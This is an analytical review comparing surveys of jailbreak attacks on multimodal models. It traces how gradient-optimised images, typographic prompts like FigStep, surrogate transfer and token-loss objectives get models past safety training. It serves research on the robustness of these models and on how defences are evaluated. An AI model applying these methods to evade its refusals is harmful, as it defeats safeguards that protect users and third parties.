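# Surveys of jailbreak attacks on multimodal and vision-language models

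## Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and models that take images and sound

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, sound or video as input as well as text. The most common kind, the vision-language model, takes pictures and text and answers in text, so someone can photograph a fuse box and ask which switch has tripped. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, but since 2023 researchers have repeatedly shown that a picture, a sound clip or a few words drawn into an image can get a model to answer them anyway. More than a dozen surveys now review such attacks. Many of the attacks use an older method, which computer-vision researchers developed from 2013 on against image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a single label such as "car" or "ostrich".

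### The path of an image through the model

LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) is a good example because its developers published the model, code and data, and its design has few parts. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from two existing models, one for images and one for conversation. Newer models can do far more, but *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, still presents LLaVA as the minimal version of the design, with an encoder, a connecting layer and a language model.

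An image starts as a grid of pixel values. Software crops the grid to a square and resizes it. In the version of LLaVA that *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) studies, the software then divides the grid into 576 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. The language model cannot use CLIP's vectors directly, so the connecting layer converts them. In the original LLaVA, this layer is a single matrix W and the conversion is H = W · Z, where Z holds the encoder's vectors and H the converted ones. Each converted vector, or visual token, has the same length as the language model's word vectors.

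The visual tokens and the tokens of the user's question (a token is a word or a piece of one) then enter the language model as one sequence, and the model produces its answer one token at a time. At this point, a patch of sky and the word "sky" are both rows in a table of numbers. Sound follows a similar route through its own encoder. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes a general pattern for any mixture of inputs, in which the model encodes each input, fuses the results and generates an output. Fusion can be as simple as joining two lists, as in LLaVA, or as complex as attention layers in which one input affects how the model processes another.

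Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the matrix W, on 595,000 pictures with captions. Then they trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples that GPT-4 had written: conversations about a picture, detailed descriptions, and questions that call for reasoning. They left the encoder unchanged in both stages, so LLaVA contains CLIP's encoder exactly as OpenAI released it, with any faults it had, and anyone who wants to study those faults can download the same encoder. The 158,000 examples taught the model to respond usefully about pictures. They were not designed to teach it to refuse, so any refusals had to come from the language model that LLaVA started with.

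### Safety training and jailbreaks

A language model first learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet and some of it toxic. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes what developers usually do next. Developers train the model on sample answers that paid workers have written. Then, in preference learning, people compare or score answers, and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. People are meant to prefer answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, and harmlessness includes refusing requests that could hurt the user or somebody else. From here on, "safety training" means the part of this process that teaches a model to refuse.

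Safety training leaves a model's earlier learning largely in place, so a model that refuses to explain something may still have the explanation in its weights. A jailbreak is an input that gets past the refusal and can bring out what the model was trained to withhold.

A jailbroken model fails to refuse a forbidden request, though it may have read the picture correctly, understood the request and answered it with skill. This differs from an ordinary mistake, such as an image classifier labelling a bus as an ostrich. Jain and colleagues classify the two separately. Of the 65 studies whose attacks and experiments they characterise in full, they assign 20 to attacks on integrity, which make the model wrong about its input, and 21 to attacks on safety, which make it produce forbidden output. They also point out that attacks on integrity are often a means to attacks on safety, and much of the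 argument about how new these attacks are depends on that overlap.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. In the classical definition, the alteration is too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier at the time, labelled correctly, and computed small pixel changes that made it label several of them "ostrich". The changes averaged about 0.65 percent of the full range of a pixel value over 64 examples.

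A test in the same paper showed that the direction of the change mattered much more than its size, which rules out fragility under any disturbance as the explanation. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51 percent right. It got none right on adversarial digits, which looked almost clean.

They posed the problem as a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Later work mostly turns this round: it fixes how large the change may be and looks for the worst result within that limit. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker solves

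max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y the correct answer and θ the model's weights. The loss L grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The attacker adds a change δ to x, chosen to make the loss as large as possible. The bars denote the size of δ, usually measured as the largest change to any single value, and the perturbation budget ε limits that size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 1/255, each value can move by at most one step of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. One alternative measure counts only how many values differ, so it permits drastic changes to a few pixels.

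Jain and colleagues write the jailbreak in almost the same form. The attacker still chooses δ within a budget, but now to maximise the probability that the output contains harmful content. This version has no correct label. The attacker wants a kind of answer that many different sentences could provide, and somebody has to judge afterwards whether a given sentence does. The budget is also less essential. Peláez-González and colleagues describe it as a way to keep the changes imperceptible, and they observe that a larger budget makes a jailbreak easier.

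How does anyone find the worst δ? Trying all of them is out of the question, and the usual answer is the gradient. During training, the gradient of the loss tells the developer which way to adjust each weight so that the loss falls. An attacker computes it for the input: holding the weights fixed, which way should each pixel move so that the loss rises? Projected gradient descent, the method that Mądry and colleagues made standard, starts from a random point within the budget and takes a small step in that direction. If the step has carried any value past the limit, the method pulls it back to the edge, which is the "projection". Then it computes a new gradient and repeats. (The name says "descent" because one can equally describe the procedure as lowering the negative of the loss.)

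Projected gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the true worst case, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks were far apart but very similar in height. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This gave researchers a test of robustness, since a model that withstands projected gradient descent should also withstand those other attacks. The conjecture covers only attackers who stay within the budget and work from gradients, and someone who writes a request in plain letters across a picture does neither.

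The method needs an input that can change by tiny amounts, such as pixel values or a sound wave. Text changes in discrete steps, with no word a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog", and Peláez-González and colleagues give this as the reason gradient methods are harder to apply to text-only language models. Adding an image or audio input to a language model gives attackers the kind of input that the older research used. Below, "optimised attack" means an attack whose image or sound was produced by a gradient method.

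### How tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that changes nobody can see alter a network's output because of isolated pockets in a very irregular function. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed nearly the opposite, that networks behave too much like simple linear functions, and based the argument on a short calculation.

Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying every input value by a weight and adding up the products, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 values. An attacker raises each value by 1/255 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 1/255 where the weight is negative. Each change adds only about 0.00004 to the score, but because all 150,528 changes push it in the same direction, together they raise it by about 5.9.

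Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. Their typical total grows with the square root of the number of values, which is about 388 here, so the score shifts by only about 0.015. Suppose the usual S-shaped function turns the score into a probability, and an image starts at −3, or a 5 percent chance of being an ostrich. The aligned change raises that chance to near 95 percent, while the random change leaves it at 5 percent.

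The aligned shift is ε · m · n, where ε is the budget, m is the average weight size and n is the number of input values. As images get larger, n grows but the budget stays the same, so under this account more pixels leave more room for attack. The handwritten digits in the early experiments had 784 pixels, and with the same weights a budget of 1/255 would shift their score by only 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger budget of 0.25 on them, arguing that the images are practically black and white, so people can still read them easily.

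Their results fit the account. For a linear model that told threes from sevens, moving each pixel by the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign is provably the worst possible change, and it raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. The same single step, which they called the fast gradient sign method, also worked on a neural network that is not linear overall. The network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. As a control, they trained such networks on randomly disturbed images. These networks still misclassified between 86 and 90 percent of the adversarial digits, as expected if random changes cancel out.

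Some evidence counts against the linear explanation as an account of deep networks, though. Many modern networks are linear only within separate regions of their input space, and the explanation assumes that an image and its altered copy lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) checked this by computing the exact regions along the line between the two. They lay in different regions, and the line crossed more boundaries in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Mądry and colleagues had already found successful changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the starting image, which a linear function would not allow. The sum above still shows why many small aligned changes can have a large effect, but it does not settle why real networks are weak in the particular directions they are. Using it to explain attacks on a vision-language model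 with billions of weights is reasoning by analogy.

### Access, transfer and success rates

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute gradients, so the possible attacks depend on the attacker's access. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and gradients, as does anyone who downloads an open model. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, like an ordinary customer of a commercial service. Jain and colleagues add a grey-box level for attackers who know some part of the system, such as its encoder. Of the 65 studies they reviewed, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 a mixture.

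These levels overlap more than the counts suggest. An attacker might compute an image against a public copy of CLIP and then send it to a commercial model that may or may not contain CLIP. Peláez-González and colleagues treat this as a black-box attack through a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker controls. Under Jain and colleagues' definitions it could be grey-box, and their own table lists one study of attacks on image understanding under both headings. Such cases are common with multimodal models because developers often build them on public encoders.

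The surrogate works only if the attack transfers, meaning that an input made against one model also succeeds against another. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) uses the term for models that differ in architecture and training data. Szegedy and colleagues reported the first figures in 2013. They made adversarial digits against one small network and fed them to a slightly smaller one, which misclassified 20.3 percent of them. In the other direction, the rate was 6.6 percent. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either network.

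Attacks that must transfer from another network are usually weaker than attacks that use the target's own gradients. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues tested a network they had trained to resist attack. It classified 46 percent of the images correctly when the attacker had its gradients, and 64 percent when the attacks had to transfer from another network.

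Those percentages are easy to interpret because a classifier's label is either correct or incorrect. Jailbreak researchers instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of telltale phrases or another language model, and two judges can disagree about an answer that agrees to help but then gives nothing useful. The rate also depends on whether researchers count individual tries or whole requests. If each try has an independent 10 percent chance of working, the success rate per try is 10 percent. If researchers allow ten tries per request and count the request as broken when any of them works, the rate for the same attack is 65 percent. Two papers can therefore report very different rates for equally strong attacks, so a survey that compares rates in a table needs to explain how each was counted for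 the comparison to be meaningful.

### What a survey adds

A survey reviews other people's papers and usually runs no experiments, so its value lies in how it organizes them. It can group attacks described in different words, identify which results can be compared, and show newcomers which problems are old. Many surveys do less. On 31 October 2025 arXiv, the server where most AI research first appears, announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would take review articles only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. arXiv described many of the review articles it had been receiving as "little more than annotated bibliographies", as quoted by 404 Media.

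Jain and colleagues similarly argue that existing surveys in their field mostly catalogue attacks and defences and seldom examine why the same attacks keep recurring across different models. Explaining this requires taking a position on the older research. If an image that jailbreaks a vision-language model works for the same reason as one that fooled AlexNet, then a decade of results on transfer, defences and how to test them already applies, and a survey that omits those results leaves readers to rediscover them. If it works for a different reason, the older results could be misleading.

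Standard reference works do not settle where attacks on multimodal models belong. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has one part for predictive AI and another for generative AI. The predictive part covers transfer and evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples. The generative part covers attacks through a user's prompt. Multimodal models take the kind of input covered in the predictive part and give the kind of output covered in the generative part, but they get their own heading only in the closing discussion.

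Multimodal jailbreaks can be seen as adversarial examples in a new setting, made by the same methods against encoders with the same weaknesses. They can also be seen as a new kind of failure, caused by language models that follow instructions and by safety training that covers text better than it covers pictures and sound. The open questions here are which view the surveys take and which one the evidence supports.

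## What the surveys cover and which earlier robustness papers they cite

A survey's reference list roughly shows which research its authors treated as background. Authors have more reason to cite the earlier papers on image classifiers if they see multimodal jailbreaks as adversarial examples in a new setting than if they see them as a new kind of failure.

Surveys of these attacks overlap a great deal. Jain and colleagues describe *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) as a survey of attacks on language models in general. Several surveys that cover images followed in 2024, including *JailbreakZoo* (Jin, Hu and colleagues), *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Daizong Liu, Yang and colleagues) and *From LLMs to MLLMs* (Wang, Long and colleagues). Two other 2024 surveys, by Zhang, Hu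 and colleagues and by Truong, Dang and Le, cover diffusion models, which generate images.

Some later papers are narrower in scope, and others are broader. *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yeo and Choi, 2025) covers only prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) covers topics ranging from poisoned training data to the risks of AI agents. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) is broader still and treats multimodal jailbreaks as one part of a section on jailbreaks.

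Three surveys are worth comparing closely because they discuss many of the same attacks but define and sort them differently. They are *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* by Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024); *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (large language models and vision-language models) by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026); and a survey by Jain and colleagues.

| | Liu, Cui and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
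|---|---|---|---|
| Version | December 2024 | January 2026 | 2026 |
| Models | Multimodal models that produce text, pictures, video or a mixture | Text-only language models and vision-language models | Models with a language model at the core and at least two kinds of input |
| Attacks | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, induced errors, hijacked instructions, poisoned training |
| Main way of sorting | Stage of the model | Technique | Attacker's goal |
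| Size | 176 reference entries | 153 reference entries | 88 works analysed, 65 of them characterised in full |

These three surveys use the word "multimodal" differently. Liu, Cui and colleagues count it as a multimodal jailbreak when a text prompt is worded to make an image generator produce a forbidden picture. Chen and colleagues include a similar attack among the typical visual jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues exclude such attacks because a typical image generator has no language model that reasons and follows instructions.

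The sizes in the table are not comparable either, because reference lists include datasets, metrics and models as well as attacks, and Chen and colleagues list at least 16 works more than once. The surveys can also give different dates for the same paper. FigStep, a typographic attack that puts a forbidden request into a picture as readable text, is dated 2023 in the lists of Liu, Cui and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues, but 2025 in Jain and colleagues' list, so the order of attacks by date can depend on which survey a reader uses.

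Still, at least eight papers on attacking or testing multimodal models appear in the reference lists of all three surveys, and all eight first came out in 2023 or 2024.

The surveys cite one another much less. Of the surveys of multimodal attacks named above, only the one by Daizong Liu and colleagues appears in all three lists. Chen and colleagues compare their work with nine earlier surveys and credit only one of them, *JailbreakZoo*, with covering vision-language models. They cite the survey by Daizong Liu and colleagues in a passage on how CLIP works without task-specific training, but leave it out of the comparison. They do not cite Liu, Cui and colleagues, although both teams include researchers at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. The gap that Chen and colleagues set out to fill was therefore narrower than their comparison suggests.

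### Two definitions of a jailbreak

Jain and colleagues, as described earlier, adapt the formula for an adversarial example, with a change δ that stays within the perturbation budget ε. Liu, Cui and colleagues define a jailbreak differently:

max E[S_harm(M(x))] subject to S_tox(x) < ε

Here x is an input the attacker has created, and M(x) is the model's output. S_harm scores how harmful that output is, S_tox scores how openly toxic the input looks, and E is the average over the attacker's inputs. The attacker wants the most harmful output they can get from inputs that look innocent enough to pass a filter.

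The two formulas use ε for unrelated quantities. In the first, ε limits the distance from an original input. In the second, which has no original input or distance, ε is the threshold at which a filter would trigger.

A typographic attack that puts black letters on a white background changes some pixels by the full range from white to black, which no meaningful budget allows under the usual measure. A count of changed pixels could allow it, since letters cover a small part of a page. The same picture qualifies under the second formula as long as the toxicity score does not register the words. An image with invisible computed noise can satisfy both definitions.

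Jain and colleagues' formula doesn't cover typographic attacks, which their survey includes, so it describes only some of the attacks they review. The formula of Liu, Cui and colleagues covers more of them, but it depends on a toxicity score that must be defined for images and audio as well as text. With a weak scorer, almost any input would count as acceptable.

The three surveys also start the history of jailbreaks at different points. Liu, Cui and colleagues start with the release of ChatGPT and the jailbreaks that then spread on social media, and write that research on jailbreaks emerged from work on language models. Chen and colleagues go back to 2007, when owners of the first iPhone removed Apple's restrictions, and identify no single first event for AI jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues take their formula from what they call foundational work on adversarial examples, and theirs is the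 only one of the three histories that includes image classifiers.

### Sorting by stage, technique, goal and modality

Liu, Cui and colleagues sort attacks into four levels, following the path of an input through the model. At the input level, the attacker can change only the input. At the encoder level, the attacker has access to the encoder and computes inputs that the encoder will represent in a harmful way. At the generator level, the attacker has access to the entire model, including gradients and internal activations, and may retrain it. At the output level, the attacker reads the model's answers and uses them to improve the next attempt. The survey sorts defences by the same four levels, so readers can see which defences act where a given attack enters.

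The levels in this scheme also largely correspond to how much access the attacker has to the model. Attacks at the input and output levels are black-box, while attacks at the other two levels require access to some or all of the model's internals. Transfer attacks are hard to classify this way because the attacker computes the attack at the encoder level of a surrogate model, then applies it at the input level of the target model.

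Chen and colleagues sort jailbreak attacks by technique. They list six groups for text-only models, including templates, fine-tuning and attacks written by another language model. They list three for vision-language models: injection through prompts, small changes to images and text, and transfer from a surrogate model, which they call a proxy.

Jain and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal. Besides the integrity and safety attacks described earlier, they include two other families. Control attacks make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's, for instance by calling a tool the user didn't request. Poisoning and backdoor attacks corrupt the model during training so that it misbehaves later when a trigger appears.

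Jain and colleagues chose this scheme because they think sorting by modality scatters related attacks. One of their examples supports this view. In *Con Instruction*, Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025) jailbroke models with optimised images and with optimised audio. A survey with separate chapters on images and audio would have to split that work or describe it twice, whereas Jain and colleagues describe it once, under safety.

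But sorting by modality groups attacks on the same kind of encoder, an advantage they do not mention. This makes it easy to compare a new audio jailbreak with the older attacks on speech recognition. Under their own scheme, optimised images appear in the integrity, safety and control families, so a reader who wants to know whether the old method accounts for the new attacks has to collect them from all three.

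The surveys classify FigStep differently. Liu, Cui and colleagues put it at the input level, among black-box attacks, in a category called "transfer injection". The name is confusing, because "transfer" here seems to mean moving a request from text into a picture, not success against a second model. Chen and colleagues discuss it with other prompt-based attacks, apart from the ones that perturb images. Jain and colleagues class it as a black-box safety attack, and a survey sorted by modality would put it under images, even though the attack relies on a sentence. Only the first two schemes separate it from optimised attacks, which matters because the research on classifiers mostly concerned optimised attacks.

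In harder cases, the classification depends heavily on who is sorting the papers. *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used optimised images against Google's chatbot. Jain and colleagues classify the study under integrity because the images made Bard describe pictures wrongly. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* classifies it under jailbreaks because the images also got past Bard's detectors for faces and toxic content. Both classifications are accurate because the study used one method for both purposes, and each survey classified it by the purpose that interested its authors more.

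Jain and colleagues say they give each attack one top-level category based on its main goal, except for one study that uses poisoned training to achieve jailbreaks. But they classify *Jailbreak in Pieces* (2023), by Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, inconsistently. That paper pairs optimised images with ordinary-looking text to get harmful answers. Jain and colleagues discuss it under integrity and map it to the weaknesses behind integrity attacks, but list it as a safety attack in a table of access levels. They also label it grey-box in that table but black-box in their summary of all 65 works.

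*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) by Qi, Huang and colleagues is also in the common core. The survey's text groups it with jailbreaks that combine modalities, but a table groups it with those that work through a single modality. Either label is defensible, because the attacker optimises an image and then asks a question in text.

These disagreements make small differences between categories meaningless. Jain and colleagues' counts of integrity and safety attacks differ by only one, so reclassifying just *Jailbreak in Pieces* could change which category is larger.

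### What Jain and colleagues counted

Large differences are safer to interpret, and the largest concerns modality. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues characterise in full, 58 use images or video and 9 use audio. Four target video specifically. Seven have no visual input at all, and two of those seven attack through text alone. By goal, the remaining families are smaller than the first two, with 14 control attacks and 11 attacks on training. (The four families add up to 66 because of the one study that counts twice.)

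The survey's list of works also allows a breakdown by access and modality together, which its authors do not give:

| Access | All works | Images or video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 36 | 33 | 3 |
| White-box | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Grey-box | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Mixed | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 65 | 58 | 9 |

Four works use both images and audio and so appear in both columns, while the two text-only works appear in neither. Over half of the visual attacks are purely black-box, compared with a third of the audio attacks. Nine works are too few to support a general claim about audio. Most published attacks on images, however, do not assume access to the target model's internals, so they must rely on transfer, repeated queries, or inputs such as readable text that need no gradients.

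Two of the nine audio works predate multimodal language models of this kind, which leaves seven. In *DolphinAttack* (2017), Zhang, Yan and colleagues sent voice assistants commands that people cannot hear, and in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner attacked a speech-to-text system. Jain and colleagues exclude attacks on speech recognisers that nobody has tested on a multimodal language model, and that rule would exclude both papers. They also say that they included some earlier foundational studies as context, which probably explains why the two are there.

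Jain and colleagues probably didn't just overlook audio, because they searched for audio attacks separately in addition to their main search of the Semantic Scholar database. They may have missed some recent work because they included only peer-reviewed papers in English, and new results in this field often circulate as preprints for a year or more. But Liu, Cui and colleagues did include preprints, and in 2024 they also called audio and video relatively underexplored. Jain and colleagues interpret the imbalance as uneven research effort and warn against treating it as a measure of risk. They are right, since a modality with few published attacks may be easier to attack than one with many.

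### Ten earlier papers

Checking each survey's reference list for the same ten papers shows how far the surveys draw on older research. Together, the ten cover most of what the older field contributed. The paper by Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example", the one by Goodfellow and colleagues gave the linear explanation, and the one by Mądry and colleagues provided the standard attack.

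Two papers by Papernot and colleagues, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) and *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), developed transfer into a practical way of attacking models without access to their internals. A citation of either counts here. The 2018 audio paper by Carlini and Wagner is also among the ten.

Four of the others concern defences. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built stronger attacks and used them to defeat a defence that had seemed strong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that many defences made gradients useless to the attacker without making the model more robust. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to guarantee that changes below a certain size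 cannot alter a classifier's answer. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, argued for adaptive evaluation, or testing each defence with attacks designed against it.

The last is *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), in which Goh, Cammarata and colleagues found that a handwritten label could change what CLIP recognised. Their finding was a precursor to today's typographic attacks.

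| Earlier work | Liu, Cui and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | – | – | Yes, credited to Goodfellow alone |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | – | – | Yes |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 or 2017 | – | Yes (2016) | Yes (2017) |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | – | – | – |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | – | – | Yes |
| Carlini and Wagner on audio, 2018 | – | – | Yes |
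| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | – | – | Yes |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | – | – | – |
| Goh and colleagues, 2021 | – | – | – |
| Total | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

None of the three surveys cites the papers by Carlini and Wagner (2017), Athalye and colleagues or Tramèr and colleagues, all of which are about how to tell whether a defence works. The older papers that the surveys do cite mostly explain how to attack or strengthen a model. None of the surveys cites Goh and colleagues either, though all three cite FigStep.

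The fixed list of ten leaves out some of the earlier robustness papers that two of the surveys cite. Chen and colleagues also cite three classic papers, from 2016, 2018 and 2019, on making attacks on image classifiers transfer better. Jain and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Xu, Evans and Qi on detecting adversarial examples by simplifying the input, as well as several older papers on poisoned training data.

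The broader check gives the same result as the narrow one for the survey by Liu, Cui and colleagues. Only eight of the 176 entries in its reference list date from before 2020, and none of those is about attacking a classifier. They are a textbook on genetic algorithms, a dataset of photographs that appears twice, a dataset of paintings, a measure of image quality, a language model, and two tools for detecting or censoring images.

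### What the citations are for

Jain and colleagues cite the older papers mainly for definitions and methods, and less for lessons about how defences fail. They credit Goodfellow and colleagues with the idea of an altered input that causes an undesired output, and Mądry and colleagues with the limit on the size of the alteration. They cite Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's paper on adversarial examples in the physical world for attacks that aim at a specific wrong output.

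The methods come next. Mądry and colleagues appear again as the source of projected gradient descent. For attackers without gradients, the survey cites Papernot and colleagues on transfer and Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) on attacks that need only a limited number of queries. (Ilyas and several co-authors published a better-known paper in 2019, which argued that adversarial examples come from real but fragile patterns in data. The survey does not cite that one.)

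Jain and colleagues write that inputs made to fool a classifier can also fool the encoder of a multimodal model, citing Goodfellow and colleagues for images and Carlini and Wagner for sound. Neither cited paper tested a multimodal model, so the citations show where the attacks came from, but the claim that they carry over needs newer evidence.

The discussion of defences cites Mądry and colleagues on adversarial training and Cohen and colleagues on robustness guarantees. Jain and colleagues say that such guarantees fit individual encoders but are still difficult to extend to the whole chain from picture to written answer.

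Early in their survey, Jain and colleagues cite "Goodfellow, 2014" for the statement that the complexity of large language models brings "novel and intricate vulnerabilities". The entry in their reference list has the title and identifier of *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Goodfellow was one of its seven authors. The survey therefore cites the oldest of the ten papers to support a claim that the vulnerabilities are new, and lists it under the wrong name, so a reader looking for Szegedy would not find it.

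Chen and colleagues use the older research only to discuss transfer. When they introduce attacks through a proxy model, they cite *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, a 2018 paper by Dong, Liao and colleagues about image classifiers. They cite Papernot and colleagues and the other classic papers on transfer together in one later section. Drawing on the older work makes sense here because the practical problem is the same.

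Chen and colleagues use "adversarial training" to mean nearly the opposite of what it means in the older research they cite. They write that attackers can derive their strategies from a proxy "via jailbreak or adversarial training". In the older research, adversarial training is a defence, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them.

### Why a paper may be missing

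Reference lists depend on a survey's scope, the journal's space limits, and rules about what may be included, so the table does not show that two of these surveys were written without knowledge of the older research. Jain and colleagues, for example, exclude attacks on plain classifiers from their corpus, so the classical papers could enter their survey only as background.

Scope explains these particular lists better than limited space does. Jain and colleagues cite six of the ten papers in a list of roughly 115 entries, while Liu, Cui and colleagues cite none in a list of 176. Liu, Cui and colleagues had to cover image and video generators as well as models that answer in text, and much of their list covers attacks on diffusion models and ways to remove unsafe content from those models. A survey organised around the older attacks, such as *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past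 10 Years* (2024) by Zhang and colleagues, would have a very different list.

Jain and colleagues do not cite Athalye and colleagues or Tramèr and colleagues, but they draw a similar lesson when they warn that simple input filtering gives only partial protection against attackers who adapt to it. They cite a 2025 study by Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues for the same problem in detectors of injected instructions.

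Readers can encounter older ideas indirectly in the same way. The eight papers in all three lists include Qi and colleagues on visual adversarial examples, Shayegani and colleagues on what they call compositional adversarial attacks, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) by Zhao, Pang and colleagues. The word "adversarial" in those titles comes from research on classifiers. Liu, Cui and colleagues also cite *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* (2023), whose authors include Carlini and Tramèr. Carlini co-wrote four of the ten older papers. Readers who follow these references will reach the older research one step later, although the survey gives them no particular reason to look for it.

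The surveys also fail to cite one another. Jain and colleagues cite neither *JailbreakZoo* nor Liu, Cui and colleagues, but nobody would conclude that they think those surveys describe a different phenomenon. Authors in a fast-moving field miss relevant work, old or new, so a single missing citation is weak evidence of which view they hold.

A pattern across several papers is stronger evidence than a single omission. If the omissions were random, the surveys would have been as likely to cite the three papers on testing defences as the papers on attack methods. With only three surveys, chance could still have produced this result. Even so, a reader who learned the subject from these surveys would learn the older field's formulas and some of its attacks, but would find no references to the papers in which researchers worked out how to check whether a defence holds.

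## The case that multimodal jailbreaks are adversarial examples in a new setting

When chatbot jailbreaks began to spread, researchers had been studying adversarial examples for about ten years. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) proposed treating the two as one subject. They defined an adversarial example as an input designed to make a neural network behave incorrectly, which covers both inputs that make an image classifier give a wrong label and inputs that make a safety-trained language model produce forbidden text. Under this definition, a computed jailbreak is an adversarial example, and the older field's methods should apply to it more or less directly.

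Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023) made the same link for language models in general in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*. They start from the altered inputs of Szegedy and colleagues, and their first example of an attack on a language model is a user who manipulates a prompt until the model gives out forbidden information. But they write that the threat "manifests differently" in language models, which are extremely large, generate text, keep track of a conversation and often run inside bigger systems. They conclude that researchers must reconsider who attacks, through which input and for what purpose. They list breaking safety training as one goal of attacks, along with degrading the model's answers and controlling what it generates.

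### One search, several losses

The link between multimodal jailbreaks and adversarial examples is easiest to check in the formulas. In the table below, the objectives with a limit are from Jain and colleagues, and those without one are from Liu, Cui and colleagues. The notation is slightly simplified.

| What the attacker wants | Objective | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | max L(F(x + δ), correct answer) | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |
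| A chosen wrong answer | min L(F(x + δ), chosen answer) | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |
| Any harmful output | max P(F(x + δ) contains harmful content) | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |
| A chosen text, y₁ to yₘ | min −Σ log p(yᵢ given x) | none |
| An encoding close to a target's | max cos(E(x), E(target)) | none |

F is the whole model, E is its encoder, and p is the probability that the model assigns to a token. cos is the cosine, which reaches its maximum of 1 when two encodings point in the same direction.

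Suppose the chosen text is a single token. The sum then has one term, −log p(y given x), which is the loss that developers normally use to train image classifiers, with the tokens of the vocabulary as the labels. In this sense a language model is a classifier with tens of thousands of labels that it applies again for every new token. For a longer text, Carlini and colleagues add up the losses of all the tokens and compute each one as if the model had already produced the tokens before it. (The formula of Liu, Cui and colleagues omits this dependence on earlier tokens.)

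Summing the loss over tokens makes long targets manageable. If a model gives each token of a five-token opening a probability of 1 percent, the whole opening has a chance of one in ten billion. If an attacker raises each token to 90 percent, the chance becomes 59 percent. Raising the probability of any of the five tokens lowers the loss, so the search never has to hit the complete text by luck.

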